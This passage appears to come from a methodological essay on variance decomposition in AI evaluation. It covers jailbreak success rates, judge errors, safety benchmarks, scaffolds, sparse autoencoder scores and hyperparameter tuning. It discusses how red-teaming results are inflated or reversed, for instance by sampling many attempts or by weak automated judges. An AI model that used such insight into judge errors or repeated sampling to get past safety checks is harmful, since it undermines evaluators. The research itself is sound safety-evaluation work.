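| Family | Target | Configurations | Best rate | Mean rate | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistral 7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
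| 1 | Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| 2 | Mistral 7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| 2 | Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| 2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The best configuration's success rate overstates what a typical configuration achieves and understates how many requests the configurations can succeed on collectively. On Llama, the best configuration succeeded on 17 requests, while at least one of the 36 configurations succeeded on 43.

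Variance shares can miss the coverage gained by using several templates. The nine configurations for the first family cross three templates with one, two or three rounds. On Mistral, the number of rounds accounts for 88% of the variance and the template for only 9%, as calculated from the published rates. With three rounds, however, the best template alone succeeded on 69% of requests, while the three templates together succeeded on 88%. A team that settled on one template because of its small variance share would lose that extra coverage.

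Maple and colleagues take this as evidence that different templates work on different requests, but at least some of the gain comes from trying more often. The three templates had success rates of 53%, 55% and 69%, so if their successes were independent, together they would cover about 93% of requests, slightly more than the actual 88%. Running the best template three times would have been a useful comparison.

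Variant sensitivity also depends on how many bad configurations the researchers include. For the second family on Mistral, 30 of the 36 configurations had rates of 28% or less, and all 30 used the weaker levels of one setting. When only configurations with the best level of that setting are included, the mean rate is 65.7% and variant sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.19. Researchers therefore need to report which configurations they tested along with either measure.

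### The number of attempts

Two success rates may not be comparable even if the judge is perfect. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one attempt and 98% with 392. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) identifies a published comparison with this imbalance. One method had a success rate of 89% from 392 responses per request, and the other had 31% from a single response. The paper likens this to testing a medical treatment by its two-year survival rate and the standard treatment by its three-year rate.

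When 160 unmodified requests were each sent to Llama 2 7B 50 times with highly random sampling, at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best specialized method in an earlier study reached 88% with about 50 attempts, though with a somewhat different judge. A new method should therefore have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the ranking of two jailbreak methods by changing how many responses each could produce. On Vicuna 7B, the first method scored 32% with one response and the second scored 64% with up to 25. When both could produce at most five, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. The change also reduced the second method from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

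### Judge errors that reverse a comparison

Nguyen and colleagues also scored eight methods on three targets with three automated judges. The first judge counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, the second was a trained classifier, and the third was Qwen3-30B with written scoring instructions. They didn't decompose the variance, but their 72 success rates are enough to do so.

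| Source of variance | All three judges | Without phrase matching |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 38% | 2% |
| Method | 13% | 10% |
| Target | 13% | 18% |
| Method × judge | 21% | 45% |
| Other interactions | 15% | 25% |

Phrase matching gave an average success rate of 68%, compared with 20% for the classifier and 27% for Qwen3, so it accounts for most of the judge's main effect. Without it, that main effect explains only 2% of the variance. But the interaction between method and judge is then the largest source of variance, because the two remaining judges rank the methods very differently. One method had a success rate of 63% with the classifier and 3% with Qwen3. Another had 7% with the classifier and 53% with Qwen3, which ranked it first. A team that looked only at main effects would conclude that the choice between these two judges hardly matters, and could then pick the wrong method.

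Either ranking could be wrong, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't check these judges against human labels, and the classifier and Qwen3 sometimes scored different responses. Qwen3 had also helped write the tests for the method it ranked first. Phrase matching made some obvious errors, however. The method that scored 3% with Qwen3 scored 96% with phrase matching, but when the researchers read 50 of the responses it drew from Vicuna, 31 merely restated the request in English.

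Chouldechova and colleagues explain mathematically how such errors distort comparisons. If α is the true success rate for single attempts, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge detects and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. In their example, two targets both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% for the first target but 90% and 30% for the second. If the first target's true rate were 55%, its measured rate would still be only 49%, so the less safe target would look safer. Using the same judge for both targets doesn't prevent this, and neither does checking that it has the same overall accuracy on each.

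A team that knows both error rates can solve for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

A red-teaming study has to estimate its judge's error rates from human labels, separately for each target and attack method. False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and the errors are independent, then among 100 harmless responses to the same request, there is a 63% chance that at least one is counted as a successful attack.

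*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides human labels for 6,642 responses from five methods and four targets. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, four common judges did only slightly better than guessing on average. Their accuracy also depended on the combination of method and target. For unmodified requests, one judge was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on Gemma 27B.

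These figures come only from responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That leaves out the easy refusals, so the figures don't measure the judges' accuracy on ordinary red-teaming data. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, or 22%. Because people didn't label the responses that the first judge passed, the labels also can't show how many real failures it missed.

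The labels can still reveal inflated success rates. The researchers multiplied each method's measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the method with the highest measured rate had the lowest corrected rate. That method generates many responses and keeps any that the judge flags, so the judge has many chances to flag a harmless one by mistake. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

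Adding judges may not solve the problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously with one another but not with people on several types of harmful request. The 98.9% agreement in CART is therefore evidence that other models would give the same verdicts, but only human labels could show whether those verdicts were correct.

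## How much of the variation comes from the evaluation itself?

A team can improve a method reliably only if better versions usually get better scores. Suppose a new steering vector is really 2 points better than the old one, but each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points because of the judge, the test items or the prompt. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points, and the worse vector will score higher about 32% of the time. Testing more versions increases the error in the highest score. If a team tests ten equally good vectors, the highest score will be 4.6 points too high on average.

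Scoring both versions in the same way removes part of the error, because the main effects of the judge and the items cancel while their interactions with the method remain. If M judges each score both methods once on the same N items, the variance of the difference is

2 × (σ_method×item² / N + σ_method×judge² / M + σ_error² / (N × M))

The main effects matter again when a team compares its score with one from another paper or with a fixed safety threshold. So a large variance share for the judge is a serious problem for some decisions and harmless for others.

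### Total evaluation error

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses the term "total evaluation error" for the combined uncertainty from every stage of an evaluation. The usual standard error counts only the variation between test items. In Messing's safety and political ideology experiments, the usual standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than one that also included variation from the judge and the prompt.

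The analysis starts with a mixed model of a single rating:

Y = μ + α_i + φ_v + τ_h + λ_m + (αφ)_iv + (ατ)_ih + (φτ)_vh + (αλ)_im + (φλ)_vm + ε + ρ

Here μ is the overall mean, α_i is the effect of item i, φ_v of prompt version v, τ_h of temperature h (how random the model's sampling is) and λ_m of judge m. The terms in brackets are interactions between two factors. ε is the error specific to one combination of levels, and ρ is the noise between repeated calls with identical settings. Messing treats items and prompts as random factors, and judges and temperatures as fixed.

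The next step comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on psychological measurement. The analyst first estimates the variance components from a crossed experiment, here by REML. The analyst then projects how precise the average score would be under a different design, by dividing each component by the number of levels that the new design averages over. With N items, V prompts, M judges and R repeats, the main terms are

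Var(average) = σ_item²/N + σ_prompt²/V + σ_judge²/M + σ_item×prompt²/(NV) + σ_item×judge²/(NM) + σ_prompt×judge²/(VM) + σ_ε²/(NVM) + σ_ρ²/(NVMR)

Two other terms represent interactions with temperature. Adding items reduces only the terms with N in the denominator, so in an evaluation with one judge, it does not reduce the error from the choice of judge.

### Judges on 141 safety items

Messing applied variance decomposition to AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. Four models responded to 36 test prompts. After removing three refusals, Messing treated each of the remaining 141 prompt-response pairs as an item. The full experiment used three judges, five versions of the judging prompt and eight repeats. The judges rated 94% of the items safe, and most of the variance came from borderline responses.

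The published shares are shares of the variance of the average score in this full design, whereas eta squared would give shares of the variance between individual ratings. The last column of the table reverses the division to show the size of each component in a single rating, on an arbitrary scale.

| Source | Share of the average's variance | Levels averaged | Size in a single rating |
|---|---|---|---|
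| Judge | 43.8% | 3 | 131 |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% | 141 | 2,933 |
| Item × judge | 16.7% | 423 | 7,064 |
| Prompt × judge | 12.4% | 15 | 186 |

The judge's main effect, meaning how strict each judge is overall, is the largest source of error in the average, but it makes up only about 1% of the variance that these four sources cause in individual ratings. Disagreement between judges about particular items makes up about two thirds of that variance. It adds less error to the average because it is spread over 423 combinations of item and judge, while the main effect is spread over only three judges. A team that wants to filter individual responses should therefore focus on disagreement about particular items, while a team that reports one average should focus more on how strict its judges are overall.

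A team can use the same components to estimate what it would gain from a larger evaluation. The reductions below are calculated from the four published shares and are approximate because they leave out the smaller components.

| Design | Number of calls | Reduction in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 141 items, 1 prompt, 1 judge | 141 | |
| 423 items, 1 prompt, 1 judge | 423 | 6% |
| 141 items, 3 prompts, 1 judge | 423 | 17% |
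| 141 items, 1 prompt, 3 judges | 423 | 39% |
| 141 items, 3 prompts, 3 judges | 1,269 | 49% |

The last row matches Messing's projection, in which three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the first design. The full grid, with five prompts and eight repeats, cuts it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost. Most of the benefit comes from the second and third judges, and a team with a small budget could stop at three judges.

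These projections depend on how well three judges represent the others a team might use, and a variance component estimated from only three judges is very uncertain. Messing repeated the analysis leaving out one judge at a time, and the three judge-related terms still accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance, compared with 73% for the full panel. No single judge therefore causes the result, but a fourth could still behave differently.

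The experiment also has no separate factor for the model being tested, because each item combines a test prompt with one model's response, so it can't show whether the judge matters more than the model. The red-teaming experiment by Gautam and colleagues varied both, and the model being tested had the larger effect.

### A benchmark where items dominate

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, gives a very different result because it has an answer key and needs no judge. Messing tested three models on 200 questions with four prompts, three temperatures and eight repeats. In that design, differences between questions account for 80% of the variance of the average score. The interaction between question and model accounts for 10.5%, the model for 6.7%, and all prompt terms together for 2.7%.

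More questions are therefore the best use of a larger budget until the team runs out of them. In simulations, following the projections meant adding questions first and then prompts. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as this plan. At large budgets, using every question but only one prompt gave about twice as much error as this plan.

The 2.7% share for prompts depends on excluding a fifth version, which didn't tell the models to answer with a letter. Many responses to it were cut off before giving an answer. If Messing had scored those as wrong, the share would have been 70%. Messing had good reason to exclude that version, because it no longer measured knowledge alone, but the 2.7% therefore applies only to prompts that someone has checked.

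### More data and a wrong answer

An evaluation with one judge and one prompt can become more misleading as it includes more comparisons. Messing showed this with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses. Three judges scored each comparison with each of five prompts, giving 15 combinations of judge and prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% confidence interval from one combination contained the average over all 15 only 78% of the time. The interval had narrowed around the average for that one combination, which differed from the average over all 15.

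Evaluation error also matters when a team tries many versions of a method and keeps the best. With K versions, the expected gain from luck is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables multiplied by the standard deviation of the evaluation error. For 27 equally good versions evaluated with one judge and one prompt, Messing estimates a gain of 56 points on the Arena's Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduces the gain to 32 points.

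Increasing the sample to 3,464 votes per model would widen the difference, with projected gains of 41 points for one judge and one prompt and 7 points for the average. The larger sample would remove most of the noise from the choice of comparisons but not the error from using a single judge and prompt.

### Scores for sparse autoencoder features

Interpretability research has a similar problem, and one study has directly compared the effects of evaluation choices with those of the method. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. To check whether a feature is interpretable, researchers show a language model some text that activates the feature and ask for an explanation. They then use another model to test how well the explanation predicts where the feature activates.

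van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested four such scores on features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strength of the activations. Detection is the AUC for telling text that activates the feature from text that doesn't, and fuzzing is a similar test of individual highlighted tokens. Purity measures whether the text that activates the feature most strongly really expresses the concept.

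The researchers varied four parts of the evaluation: the text corpus (four options), the random draw of examples (five), the model that writes the explanation (two) and the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases). For comparison, they also varied the autoencoder architecture (three options). The table gives the percentage of variance due to each, with 95% intervals.

| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
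|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 (29–48) | 50 (46–54) | 5 (4–7) | 4 (2–6) | 2 (1–5) |
| Pythia, detection | 60 (47–72) | 20 (16–24) | 11 (6–18) | 8 (5–12) | 1 (0–3) |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 (32–68) | 11 (10–13) | 11 (8–15) | 29 (15–46) | 0 (0–2) |
| Pythia, purity | 24 (20–28) | 63 (57–68) | 7 (5–9) | 7 (5–10) | 0 (0–1) |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 (31–48) | 47 (43–52) | 5 (4–7) | 5 (3–8) | 3 (1–5) |
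| Apertus, detection | 46 (37–57) | 17 (15–19) | 9 (7–10) | 13 (8–20) | 15 (9–23) |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 (17–44) | 8 (8–9) | 6 (5–7) | 57 (38–80) | 0 (0–1) |
| Apertus, purity | 23 (20–26) | 62 (56–68) | 9 (7–11) | 5 (4–7) | 1 (1–3) |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, and a few differ from those in the main text. For simulation on Pythia, for example, the draw's share is 50% in the appendix but 59% in the main text. Each row adds up to about 100%, so the shares seem to leave out both the residual and the differences between features. The intervals are much too narrow to describe a wider population of draws or explainers, since the experiment had only five draws and two explainers.

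Even so, architecture accounts for 3% or less in seven of the eight rows. If one autoencoder scores higher than another from a different paper, a researcher can't safely credit the architecture. A comparison within one paper is safer, because both autoencoders can share the same corpus and draw. It's unclear how much safer, because the experiments were only partly crossed and the model had no interactions between architecture and the evaluation. The largest difference between architectures on Pythia was a moderate 0.44 standard deviations for simulation, but the same two architectures were almost equal on fuzzing.

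The choice of examples has a surprisingly large effect on the score. Each draw consisted of ten of the 100 examples that activated a feature most strongly. On Pythia, the mean simulation score was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If the examples were sampled independently for each feature, chance should move the mean by only about 0.02, given 239 features with a standard deviation of about 0.3 between them. Something must therefore have changed for many features at once, perhaps because each draw took examples from the same positions in every feature's ranking. If so, testing more features wouldn't remove the error, but using more draws would.

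A stable average can also hide changes in the scores of individual features. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Someone using these scores to choose features for steering would be choosing almost at random. Comparing the explanations wouldn't reveal these changes. One feature had nearly identical explanations in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 each time.

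Some of the variation between corpora may be legitimate rather than error, because a feature that responds to legal terms should score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. Van der Ben and colleagues note that scores were also unstable between two general collections of web text, where this explanation is less convincing. They recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws before comparing architectures, since this check takes the fewest resources and draws were often the largest source of variance.

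### Benchmarks and scaffolds

A safety score can also depend on the software around the model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks, either directly or inside one of three scaffolds. Scaffolds are programs that organize calls to a model and combine the outputs. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first answer. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into smaller ones, sends them to separate calls and combines the answers.

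Across 60,112 scored responses, the benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance and the scaffold 0.5%. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark explained 1.5%, and the interaction between model and benchmark 1.9%.

A share of 0.5% can reflect a sizeable difference in safety, because each outcome is a single response scored as safe or unsafe, and such scores vary greatly even when nothing about the evaluation changes. The safe rates were 75.9% for direct calls, 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% for map-reduce. The variance of these four rates is about 0.0009, while that of a yes-or-no outcome with an average of 73.7% is 0.737 × 0.263 = 0.194. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.4%, close to the published share. The share is below 1% even though the safe rate drops by more than 7 points from direct calls to map-reduce, or one extra unsafe response in every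 14.

Individual effects were much larger. Map-reduce lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score by 37.8 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 0.25, so the choice between direct calls and map-reduce accounts for at least 0.189² / 0.25 = 14% of the variance for that model and benchmark. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, but the average change across models was only 0.4 points. A team that stopped testing scaffolds because of the 0.5% share would miss these effects.

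The benchmark's large share of the variation is also easy to misread because the tests define safety differently. When called directly, models gave the safe answer 90.8% of the time on a test of social bias but only 33.8% of the time on a test of sycophancy. This gap shows that an average over benchmarks depends heavily on which ones the team includes, but it doesn't show that one behavior is 57 points safer than the other.

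Gringras estimated how reliably a composite of the four benchmarks measures differences between models. The estimated generalizability coefficient, which is the share of variance in the composite that reflects consistent differences between models, was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. If 0.251 were exact and all the error came from the choice of benchmarks, a team would need about 48 similar benchmarks to reach 0.8. If the upper limit were correct, the four would already be enough. The experiment included too few models and benchmarks to distinguish between these possibilities.

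### What the map-reduce score measures

Part of the map-reduce effect comes from the test format. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually left out the answer options when it wrote the smaller questions. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions and recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of five models, but none for Llama 4. Adding the options also changed the prompts, so the options alone may not explain the recovery. Still, a team that retrained its model to be more truthful because of the original loss could have been working on the wrong problem.

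Gringras also gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The models resisted sycophancy in 33.7% of multiple-choice responses and 53.3% of open-ended ones. GPT-5.2 did best on the multiple-choice questions and Opus 4.6 on the open-ended ones. But a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the scoring method.

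Changing only the scoring can also reverse a conclusion. Gringras first used a program that looked for phrases typical of refusals, then rescored the same responses with a language model. The measured change in DeepSeek's responses to borderline requests went from −14.2 points, an apparent weakening, to +3.6. The first method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

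### Rankings that depend on the settings

Teams often need an evaluation to rank models. Changing the evaluation can change that ranking only if it affects some models' scores more than others, which is called an interaction. In *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues found that interactions accounted for 41% to 54% of the variance on their free-form benchmarks.

They compared three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks, varying the prompt, the sampling settings, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. One scoring method extracts an answer from the text the model writes. The other compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. For models A and B, the researchers count the configurations in which each one wins and calculate

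minority share = min(wins for A, wins for B) / number of configurations

A share of 0% means the lead never reverses, and 50% means each model wins half the time. The table shows the highest share among the three pairs of models.

| Benchmark | All configurations | Written answers only | Answer probabilities only | Orders of the three models reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 36.1% | 0% | 5 of 6 |
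| BBQ (social bias) | 43.8% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 4 of 6 |
| ToxiGen (hate speech) | 35.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% | 5 of 6 |
| XSTest (excessive refusal) | 29.2% | 36.1% | 16.7% | 6 of 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 25.0% | | 25.0% | 3 of 6 |

For one pair of models on TruthfulQA, the model that won less often still won in 23 of 48 configurations. Scoring by answer probabilities never reversed the order of any pair, so one model in this pair must have won at least 23 of the 36 configurations that scored written answers, while the other won at least ten of the 12 that scored answer probabilities. The two scoring methods therefore mostly favored different models. Using only one scoring method would make the ranking more stable, but the team would first have to decide which one measures truthfulness better.

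On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any order of the three models by choosing the settings. One of the six orders appeared only with the more random sampling setting, and five remained without the less standard settings. The minority share counts a lead of one question the same as a lead of 20 points, so close competitors will have a high share. The share also depends on which settings the researchers included, so it doesn't estimate how often published rankings are wrong.

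Specifying the settings may not be enough to reproduce a score. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B through three widely used evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. The model's scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, partly because the packages scored different forms of the answers. If a team testing a safety method switched packages mid-project, the switch could easily change the scores by more than any real improvement from the method.

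### Noise and shared bias

Averaging over judges helps only with errors that differ between them. Suppose judge m gives a method the score

score = true value + b + d_m + e

where b is a bias that all the judges share, d_m is the judge's own bias and e is the noise in one rating. If the judges' own biases average zero across the population of judges, the expected squared error of an average over M judges with R ratings each is

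b² + σ_d² / M + σ_e² / (M × R)

More ratings from the same judge reduce only the last term, while more judges reduce the last two. Nothing in the design reduces b, the bias that the judges share. For example, if a model actually fails 20% of the tests and three judges report 11%, 12% and 13%, the average is 12% with a standard error of 0.6 points. More judges of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 20%. Variance decomposition can't detect this bias because the bias is the same in every rating.

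A reliable score stays similar when irrelevant conditions change, and a valid score measures what it is supposed to measure. Messing and van der Ben et al. both state that their methods address reliability. An evaluation can be reliable without being valid. For example, the red-teaming judges agreed almost unanimously with one another but not with people.

Averaging can still improve accuracy when judges make different mistakes. In Messing's Chatbot Arena experiment, averaging across three judges and five prompts raised agreement with human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated responses from 1 to 5. When they chose between two responses directly, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%. Some of the remaining disagreement arises because people also disagree with each other about which response is better.

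A bias that all the judges share cancels in a comparison of two methods only if it affects both equally. If every judge prefers long answers and one method produces longer answers, that method will look better no matter how many judges the team uses. Messing suggests recalibrating or removing a judge whose average differs greatly from the others, and reviewing the individual items on which judges disagree. Neither step would find a preference that all the judges share.

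Finding the bias requires human labels or items with known answers, ideally for each method under comparison. If people correctly label 200 randomly chosen responses and the true failure rate is 20%, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 2.8 percentage points. A sample of that size would usually expose the eight-point bias in the example above.

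## When does a large share of variance justify more effort?

A large share of variance justifies more work on a factor only if the team can change that factor and expects the gain to be worth the effort. The share alone doesn't establish either condition, because it depends on which options the researchers tried and whether they analyzed single results or averages. It also describes differences across all the tested configurations, including many that no team would use.

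### The range of options

Suppose an outcome is the sum of two inputs that vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. Each input has a variance of 1/3 and accounts for 50% of the total. If the researchers halve the range of the first input, its variance falls to a quarter of what it was, or 1/12, and its share falls to

(1/12) / (1/12 + 1/3) = 20%

The second input's share rises to 80%, although a change of 0.1 in either input still moves the outcome by 0.1. A single unusual option can shift the shares just as much. In the red-teaming matrix, leaving out one challenger cut the challengers' share from 74% to 40%.

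Lewontin made this objection about human genetics in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974). Geneticists use variance decomposition to calculate heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. Lewontin called the result a "local analysis" because it depends on the genes and environments present in one population. If everyone carries the same version of a gene, that gene contributes no variance, however much the body depends on it. Similarly, a design choice can account for a small share of the variance because it doesn't matter or because the researchers tried only similar options.

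Lewontin was mainly attacking the belief that high heritability makes a trait hard to change. A trait with 100% heritability can still change completely after a simple change in the environment, as treatments for inherited disorders of metabolism show. If nobody in the population has experienced the helpful environment, it adds nothing to the variance. Similarly, design options that a team leaves out of its experiment add nothing to the measured variance, though one of them may be the biggest improvement available. Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, wrote that some researchers still under-appreciated several of Lewontin's points 30 years later.

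### Single results and averages

The share of variance that a design choice explains also depends on the unit of analysis. Suppose one version of a method succeeds 40% of the time and another 60%. Each rate is 0.10 from the mean of 0.50, so the variance between versions is 0.01. Individual yes-or-no results have a variance of 0.25, so the choice of version explains 4% of it. If the researchers analyze the two success rates instead, the choice of version explains 100% of the variance.

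*A Variance Explanation Paradox* (Abelson, 1985) estimates how much of the variance in whether a baseball player gets a hit on a single attempt is explained by differences in skill between players. A player's batting average is the proportion of official attempts that produce a hit, and Abelson took major-league averages to have a mean of 0.270 and a standard deviation of 0.025. A single attempt is either a hit or not, so its variance is 0.270 × 0.730 = 0.197, and differences in skill explain 0.025² / 0.197 = 0.3% of it. Abelson asked psychologists and graduate students at Yale to guess this percentage, and the median of their 61 guesses was 25%.

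The difference between good and bad players is still important, because its effects build up over a season and across a team. If each average covers n results, the share is

share = σ_between² / (σ_between² + σ_single² / n)

where σ_single² is the variance of single results from the same version or player. The table applies this formula to both examples.

| Results in each average | Success rates of 40% and 60% | Batting skill |
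|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 81% | 24% |
| 500 | 95% | 61% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

The psychologists' guess would have been about right for averages over 100 attempts. James Hanley, a biostatistician at McGill University, argued in an unpublished reply that the wording of the question may have inflated the guesses. He also thought the result was less a paradox than a property of yes-or-no outcomes, which are hard to predict one at a time even for someone who knows the odds.

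An important effect can also explain little of the variance when the outcome is rare. According to *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained*, aspirin cut the risk of a heart attack roughly in half in one study but explained only 0.11% of the variance. If a safety method reduced a model's rate of serious failures from 2 in 1,000 responses to 1 in 1,000, it would explain less than 0.02% of the variance in single responses, yet it would prevent 1,000 failures in every million responses. Similarly, scaffolds explained only 0.5% of the variance despite a drop of more than 7 points.

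Averaging results can also make a trivial design choice look important. If two versions of a method succeed exactly 50.0% and 50.1% of the time, the choice between them accounts for all the variance in the two rates, even though it hardly matters. Researchers therefore need to report the size of the effect in its original units and the number of results behind each average.

### Factors that a team can't change

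The factor with the largest share of variance may be outside a team's control. Teams usually can't swap the behavior they want to steer for an easier one, and they can't make the questions on an established benchmark less varied. Sometimes a team controls a factor but has no good way to use the variance, as Robertson and colleagues found when they tried to build better steering vectors from the question effect.

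A factor outside the team's control can still be worth studying if it affects which option the team should choose. mogp-emulator's *Illustrations of decision-based sensitivity analysis* gives an example with the loss

loss = y₁ × (y₂ + (y₁ − d)²)

The team chooses d to minimize the loss, while y₁ and y₂ are uncertain and nonnegative. A larger y₂ increases the loss, but the best d is the one closest to y₁, whatever y₂ is. If the two inputs are independent, learning y₂ therefore has no value. In the numerical version, y₂ is slightly informative about y₁, so learning y₂ reduces the expected loss by 0.17, compared with 4.67 for learning y₁.

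For factors outside its control, a team should look mainly at their interactions with the choices it does control. In a probe experiment, for example, y₂ might be a difficulty that lowers every probe's AUC equally, so measuring it more precisely wouldn't help the team choose a probe. But if one prompt works best on sales conversations and another on medical advice, learning which kind of conversation the deployed model will have would help the team choose a prompt.

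### Effects that averages hide

Interactions can also hide large effects of the team's own choices. Suppose four probes have these invented AUCs:

| | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The prompt, the layer and their interaction each account for a third of the variance. Changing the layer does nothing with prompt 1 and adds 0.20 with prompt 2, so its main effect of 0.10 describes neither prompt. Averaging would hide such differences even more in a larger experiment. For example, a change that adds 0.20 on one of 20 datasets and nothing on the others has a main effect of 0.01.

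Removing one source of variation can increase the total variance, although people often assume it must reduce it, a misunderstanding that Lewontin described. In the example, the variance of the four AUCs is 0.0075. Always using the earlier layer reduces it to zero, but always using the later layer raises it to 0.0100. The team can't tell from the variance shares whether fixing the layer will raise or lower the total.

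Wever and colleagues point out a related weakness of variance as a guide to tuning. Letting a second setting vary can lower the variance, as it does here for a team that starts with the later layer, even though letting a search change that setting can never make the best available result worse.

A small interaction in one experiment is weak evidence that the interaction is small elsewhere. Lewontin imagined two genotypes that do equally well on average across all temperatures, with one better in the cold and the other better in the heat. In a population that lives mostly in the cold, an analysis of variance would find a strong genetic effect and very little interaction. Real data on the survival of fruit fly larvae at three temperatures showed many such reversals. A team that tests its layers only on small models could likewise miss a reversal on large ones.

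### The whole space and the best settings

A large main effect may come entirely from options the team has already rejected, which is why PED-ANOVA can rank factors differently from functional ANOVA. Watanabe and colleagues built a simple function to show this. Its four inputs range from −5 to 5, and the best results occur when all of them are close to zero. Over the whole space, the first input matters most and the fourth matters least. When every input is within 1 of zero, the second matters most and the first matters least, so a team that used the whole-space ranking to plan its final improvements would start with the least important input.

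*Auto-PyTorch Tabular* (2020), which describes a system that designs and tunes neural networks, measures the importance of settings with both functional ANOVA and a local measure. The local measure starts from the best configuration found and changes one setting at a time. A setting's importance is the variance produced by changing it, divided by the sum of these variances across all settings. Baba and colleagues cite evidence that local and global importance can disagree and that they complement each other.

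But even a setting with a large share of local variance may leave no room for improvement. In the six-probe example that introduced variance shares, the best configuration combines prompt 3 with the earlier layer. The three prompts give AUCs of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.83 with that layer, and the two layers give 0.83 and 0.81 with prompt 3. The local importance is 98.9% for prompt and 1.1% for layer, yet any change makes the probe worse. Watanabe and colleagues don't consider this measure truly local, because it uses each setting's full range, including values far from the best one.

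Tunability comes closer to what a team needs, because it measures gains over a default. In *Tunability*, Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018) estimated it for six common learning algorithms on 38 datasets. They compared tuning with the defaults in standard software packages and with better defaults chosen to work well across the datasets. The table shows the average gain in AUC for four of the settings.

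| Setting | Range searched | Usual range of best values | Gain over package default | Gain over better default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neighbors (nearest neighbors) | 1–30 | 10–30 | 0.031 | 0.006 |
| Complexity penalty (decision tree) | 0–1 | 0–0.008 | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Kernel width setting, gamma (support vector machine) | 0.001–1,024 | 0.003–18 | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| Learning rate (gradient boosting) | 0.001–1 | 0.002–0.355 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

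The first three settings seem almost equally worth tuning with the package defaults. Once those defaults are improved, only gamma still offers a large gain, probably because its best value varies by dataset. For the number of neighbors and the complexity penalty, finding a better default once provides most of the benefit.

The study also helps explain van Rijn and Hutter's result for random forests, in which the minimum leaf size was one of the two settings that accounted for the most variance. Probst and colleagues estimated that tuning a similar setting would raise AUC by only 0.001 on average, compared with 0.003 for the number of features considered at each split. The two studies used different datasets and software, so the comparison isn't exact.

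Tuning settings one at a time can still miss a joint gain. For decision trees, two settings that control minimum group size produced gains of 0.006 and 0.004 when tuned separately. Tuning them together gained 0.011, because raising one often helps only if the other rises too.

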